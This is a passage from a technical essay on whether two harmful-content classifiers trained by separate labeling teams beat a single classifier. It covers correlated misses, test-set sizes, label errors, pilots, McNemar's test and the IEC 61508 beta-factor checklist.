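Using 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For these two rates, the numerator is 0.40 and the denominator is 0.00016, so the developer needs about 2,500 harmful texts. If the labels for these texts come out of the budget of 20,000, they use an eighth of it, which leaves 17,500 for training and raises the single classifier's miss rate from 5% to 5.2%.

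| True ρ | Harmful texts the pair lets through | Cost of choosing wrongly, in percentage points | Harmful test texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.7% | 2.3 | 620 |
| 0.30 | 3.6% | 1.4 | 1,800 |
| 0.40 | 4.5% | 0.5 | 14,600 |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 0.4 | 25,400 |
| 0.60 | 6.3% | 1.3 | 2,500 |
| 0.80 | 8.0% | 3.0 | 470 |

Near the break-even point, the test would need more labels than the whole budget contains, but a wrong choice there does little damage. A few hundred harmful texts are enough to avoid the more damaging mistakes.

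Finding harmful texts can cost more than labeling them. If 3.6% of traffic is harmful, annotators would have to read about 70,000 random texts to find 2,500. The developer can't avoid this work by collecting only texts that the classifiers flagged, because the collection would contain no joint misses.

Estimating ρ takes fewer texts than comparing J with 5%. About 840 are enough to tell a ρ of 0.46 from one of 0.60, because a sample that happens to be difficult raises J and the two miss rates together, and much of this cancels out in ρ. But the developer would still need accurate miss rates to calculate ρ*, and with small samples even the estimate of ρ is imprecise. The intervals that Alotaibi and Ahmed report for pairs of safeguards have a median width of 0.34, and an interval that wide around 0.46 covers joint miss rates from 3.5% to 6.5%.

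Proving that two classifiers are nearly independent is harder still. Let p_tol be the failure rate that a developer tolerates for the whole system. Two independent parts achieve it if each fails with probability √p_tol, and Gottschalk and colleagues point out that the correlation must then be no larger than about √p_tol as well. Even if the true correlation is zero, an estimate from n test cases has a standard error of about 1/√n. For its margin of error, z/√n, to stay below √p_tol, the developer needs

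n ≈ z²/p_tol

test cases, where z depends on the confidence required. At 95% confidence in an upper limit, z² is about 2.7. Testing the whole system directly takes 3/p_tol cases without a single failure, so proving the low correlation saves almost nothing.

This is a serious obstacle for self-driving cars. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, in their most favorable scenario, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labeled camera frames. Two independent systems would need only 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them raises that to 37 billion. The same problem arises with software. Popov and colleagues note that if two programs each fail on about one input in 100,000, a million tests can't show whether they fail together more or less often than independent programs would.

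Classifiers fail often enough to make direct testing practical. For a filter that may let through 0.4% of harmful texts, the test needs about 680 texts by one formula and 750 by the other. A developer should therefore test the pair as a whole and use the correlation ρ mainly to understand the result.

### What wrong test labels do to the result

Suppose 2% of the test texts labeled harmful are really harmless. Both classifiers rightly let them through, so each one counts as a joint miss. For the pair at its break-even point, each classifier's measured miss rate rises from 9.8% to 11.6%, J from 5.0% to 6.9%, and ρ from 0.46 to 0.54. A developer who compares 0.54 with a ρ* of 0.46 would reject a pair that is as good as the single classifier.

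Comparing the options on the same test texts avoids this mistake. The single classifier also lets the harmless texts through, so its measured miss rate rises to 6.9% and the two options remain tied. Both measured rates still overstate how much harm gets through, which matters if the developer has promised to keep it below a limit.

Labeling errors may explain one result from the image experiment. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted test images into eight groups by the combined confidence of two networks. For networks trained on separate data, the correlation of errors was at least 0.99 in the most confident group on both datasets, and below 0.3 in the least confident. Two accurate networks would both confidently classify a mislabeled image correctly and be marked wrong. They would also both be wrong about a letter that looks exactly like another one, so the pattern doesn't prove that the labels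 were at fault.

When an automated grader decides whether an attack succeeded, its mistakes can have the same effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed list the shared grader as one possible explanation for correlated failures, along with how difficult the behaviors are, how the benchmark was built and the goal of the attack.

Harms that the guidelines don't cover bias the test in the opposite direction. If the guidelines classify a kind of fraud as harmless, the test set contains no examples of it labeled harmful. Suppose this fraud makes up 2% of all harmful texts and both classifiers miss it. The pair at its break-even point then lets through 6.9% of harmful texts, but the test result is 5.0%.

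This second bias can also hide the benefit of a second team. If the second team's guidelines cover the fraud and its classifier catches 90% of it, the pair actually lets through 5.1% and the single classifier 6.9%. A test set labeled under the first team's guidelines would still show both letting through 5.0%.

To correct the first bias, reviewers can recheck every text labeled harmful that any option lets through. With 2,500 test texts, they would have to recheck a few hundred at most. Rechecking only the pair's joint misses would bias the comparison against the single classifier, because its apparent misses would still include labeling errors.

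Harms that the test labels miss are harder to find. Reviewers who follow neither team's guidelines can read texts labeled harmless in the test set, starting with those that a classifier flagged. They should also read some that no classifier flagged, but a small sample proves little. If they find nothing harmful in 300 random texts, the share of harmful ones could still be up to 1%. If 3.6% of traffic is labeled harmful, counting the missed texts would then increase the number of harmful texts by more than a quarter.

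### Why a small pilot can mislead

A team can run a pilot by training small versions of both classifiers and measuring how often they miss the same texts. The result may not hold for the full versions, because the correlation ρ changes as the classifiers improve. In preliminary modeling, Littlewood and colleagues found that dependence between programs can rise or fall as the programs become more reliable, which matches the opposite trends in the software data.

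The difficulty model explains why. In the next table, 10% of harmful texts are hard and the rest are easy. Each classifier misses 18.5% of harmful texts in the pilot and 7.7% after full training.

| What more labels improve | Stage | Misses on easy texts | Misses on hard texts | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only easy texts | Pilot | 15% | 50% | 0.07 |
| Only easy texts | Full training | 3% | 50% | 0.28 |
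| Mostly hard texts | Pilot | 10% | 95% | 0.43 |
| Mostly hard texts | Full training | 7% | 14% | 0.01 |

In the first case, the pilot makes the pair look better than it will be, because the two classifiers' mistakes on easy texts rarely coincide and hide the mistakes they share on hard ones. In the second case, the pilot makes the pair look much worse than it will be. The developer can't tell from the learning curve which case applies, since the overall miss rates are identical.

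Running the pilot at several sizes helps somewhat. A developer could train both classifiers on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 labels each and record the joint misses for each type of harm. If the joint misses hardly fall for some types, ρ will probably rise with further training. This is still extrapolation, and a type of harm too rare to appear in the pilot can change the result later.

### Average harm or a guaranteed limit

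When the miss rates are known, the joint miss rate J = p² + ρp(1 − p) is linear in ρ, so its expected value depends only on the mean of ρ. If a developer thinks ρ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the pair will let through either 2.7% or 6.3% of harmful texts. The average is 4.5%, the same as at ρ = 0.4. The single classifier lets through 5%, so the pair is the better choice if the aim is to let through as little harm as possible on average.

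Suppose a developer has promised a regulator that at most 5.5% of harmful texts will get through. That limit has to hold even at the upper end of the plausible range for ρ, and at a ρ of 0.6 the pair lets through more than 5.5%. The single classifier is therefore the better choice for this developer, even though it lets more harmful texts through on average.

Popov and colleagues show that the measured benefit of pairing can depend heavily on the measure of risk. Pairing the Knight-Leveson programs cut the average failure rate by a factor of 64, but it cut the chance that a system ever fails by a factor of only 3.5, from 78% to 22%.

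They also give a bound that doesn't require knowing ρ. A pair never fails more often than its better member, so its failure rate can exceed a limit only if both members' rates do. If the two development efforts succeed or fail independently, the chance that the pair exceeds the limit is at most the product of the members' chances of exceeding it. To be 90% sure that the pair stays within the limit, it is then enough to be 68% sure of each member.

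For classifiers, this bound protects against a bad batch of labels. Suppose each labeling effort independently has a 10% chance of producing a classifier that misses more than 12% of harmful texts at the chosen threshold. The chance that the pair misses more than 12% is then at most 1%, while a single classifier whose labels all come from one such team could still have the full 10% risk. However, the bound doesn't help with a limit of 5%, because each half-budget classifier misses 9.8% even when everything goes well. It also fails if both teams follow the same faulty guidelines, because their errors are then not independent.

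### When a pilot is worth its labels

A pilot can improve the choice only if some possible result would change it. The pair beats the single classifier for any ρ between 0.1 and 0.4, so if a developer is confident that ρ lies in that range, measuring it more precisely won't change the decision. The measurement may still be useful for a safety claim.

The developer who thinks ρ is either 0.2 or 0.6 has more to gain from a pilot. About 360 harmful test texts are enough to identify the right value 95% of the time, whichever it is. If the pilot's result carries over to the full classifiers, using it to choose between one classifier and two lowers the expected share of harmful texts let through from 4.5% to about 4.0%, even after subtracting the 360 labels from the training budget.

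If ρ is known to lie between 0.44 and 0.50, the result could also change the choice. But the best possible improvement is 0.4 percentage points, and achieving it reliably would take more than 25,000 test texts. The developer should save the labels and decide on other grounds, such as computing costs. Popov and colleagues similarly observe that developers can't expect exact forecasts of what a technique will deliver, but that rough ones are often enough.

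To run a pilot, the developer must also pay most of the second team's fixed cost before the team labels its first text, and so before learning whether the team is worth having. Once that money is spent, there is little reason to base the final choice on a pilot.

### Choosing after the labels arrive

The developer can instead have both teams label their full shares and compare the finished classifiers. This works because the same 20,000 labels can train every option.

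1. Each team labels 10,000 texts without discussing them with the other. Both use the same format, which records the type of harm and its severity as well as "harmful" or "harmless".
2. Reviewers from outside the two teams label a common test set of texts that appear in neither training set. Where they disagree, another reviewer decides, without seeing any classifier's score.
3. The developer picks two classifier designs, for example two different underlying models, and trains both on all 20,000 labels. This gives the shared-label pair, and the better of the two on a separate validation set serves as the single classifier. The developer then trains one design on each team's labels to get the split pair.
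4. Using another set of harmless texts, the developer sets the thresholds so that all three options block the same total share.
5. All three options process the same harmful test texts, and the developer compares their misses with a paired test.

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for this purpose. It ignores the texts on which two options agree. If b is the number of texts that only the first option misses and c the number that only the second misses, the test calculates

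(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the two options were equally good, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. Suppose that out of 2,500 harmful texts, the single classifier misses 125 and the split pair misses 90, with 60 missed by both. Then b is 125 − 60 = 65, c is 90 − 60 = 30, and the result is 12.9, which is strong evidence for the pair. If the same numbers of misses came from two separate test sets, the result would be only about 6. Comparing three options with each other takes three tests, and a cautious developer would require a result above about 5.7 in each.

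Testing both options on the same texts saves the most labels when the options miss many of the same ones. For example, the single classifier might miss 5% of harmful texts and the split pair 6.3%, with 3.5% missed by both. A shared test set would then need about 2,100 harmful texts to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while separate test sets would need about 5,200 for each option.

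If the options cost the same to run, the one with the fewest misses is still the best guess even when the result is below the cutoff, so such a result isn't in itself a reason to keep the single classifier. If the developer has to guarantee a maximum miss rate, the upper end of the confidence interval for that rate matters more than the comparison between options. In the example, the pair's 90 misses are 3.6% of the test set, and the true rate could be as high as about 4.3% at 95% confidence.

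Two parts of this procedure are irreversible. The first is paying the second team's fixed cost. If it takes 10% of the budget, only 18,000 labels remain, and a developer who returns to the single classifier gets a miss rate of 5.16% instead of 5%. That is a fairly small increase for keeping all three options open, but if the fixed cost is 40% of the budget, the miss rate is 5.8%.

The second is incompatible guidelines. If one team labels a story about a robbery as harmful and the other labels such stories as harmless, pooling their labels hurts both the single classifier and the shared-label pair. This is easier to repair if both teams record types and severities, because the developer can later decide that fictional violence below some severity is harmless and convert both sets of labels. If one team never recorded a distinction, the developer has to pay for new labels to recover it.

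### What engineers do when they have no data

Some developers have to choose before either team has labeled anything. Engineers who design factory shutdown systems face the same problem, because they need a beta factor before the equipment has run long enough to fail. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets them estimate it with a checklist.

The checklist has 37 questions in eight groups, covering topics such as physical separation, diversity, procedures and training (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024, *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*). One question asks whether different designers designed the redundant parts without communicating with each other, which is close to asking whether two labeling teams worked separately. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta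 factor. This factor always lies between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*).

These scores are less precise than they look. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no information about what the points are based on. Hauge and colleagues criticize the checklist because real improvements change the beta factor too little, and separating two redundant components better may not change it at all.

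Field data also conflict with the checklist's range. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and suggested beta factors of 11% to 20% for different kinds of equipment. The 2013 edition of an industry handbook gave 5% to 7% for the same equipment, though SINTEF's *PDS data handbook* (2021) has since updated its common-cause values. In contrast, *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) argues that the checklist often gives overly cautious estimates that lead to unnecessary expense. In her railway data, common-cause failures came mainly from how people operated the systems, whereas the standard concentrates on design. A checklist can therefore give estimates that are too low or too high, depending on the industry.

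Even good records don't produce a single estimate. Hauge and colleagues counted 54 dangerous failures of level sensors, of which 13 occurred in three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24%. Treating each event as if it had disabled only two sensors gives 13%, and a third method, which assumes that the sensors work in groups of nine, gives 18%. The records didn't show which sensors backed each other up, so there was no way to tell from the data which figure was right.

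A classifier developer shouldn't use the checklist's numbers. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, restricts the method to common-cause failures related to hardware, whereas two classifiers share mistakes because of their data and training. The checklist's scale, which stops at a correlation of 0.10, is also far too low. At 0.10, the split pair in the running example would let through only 1.8% of harmful texts and easily beat the single classifier, but at the 0.58 from the image experiment it would do worse than the single classifier.

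A developer can ask whether the two teams share guidelines, whether their texts come from the same source, whether the same language model suggests labels to both, and whether the classifiers start from the same underlying model. These questions are more useful than the score because each "yes" identifies a shared cause of error that the developer may be able to remove cheaply before labeling begins. Turning the answers into an estimate of ρ would first require measuring ρ for many pairs of classifiers and checking which answers predict it.
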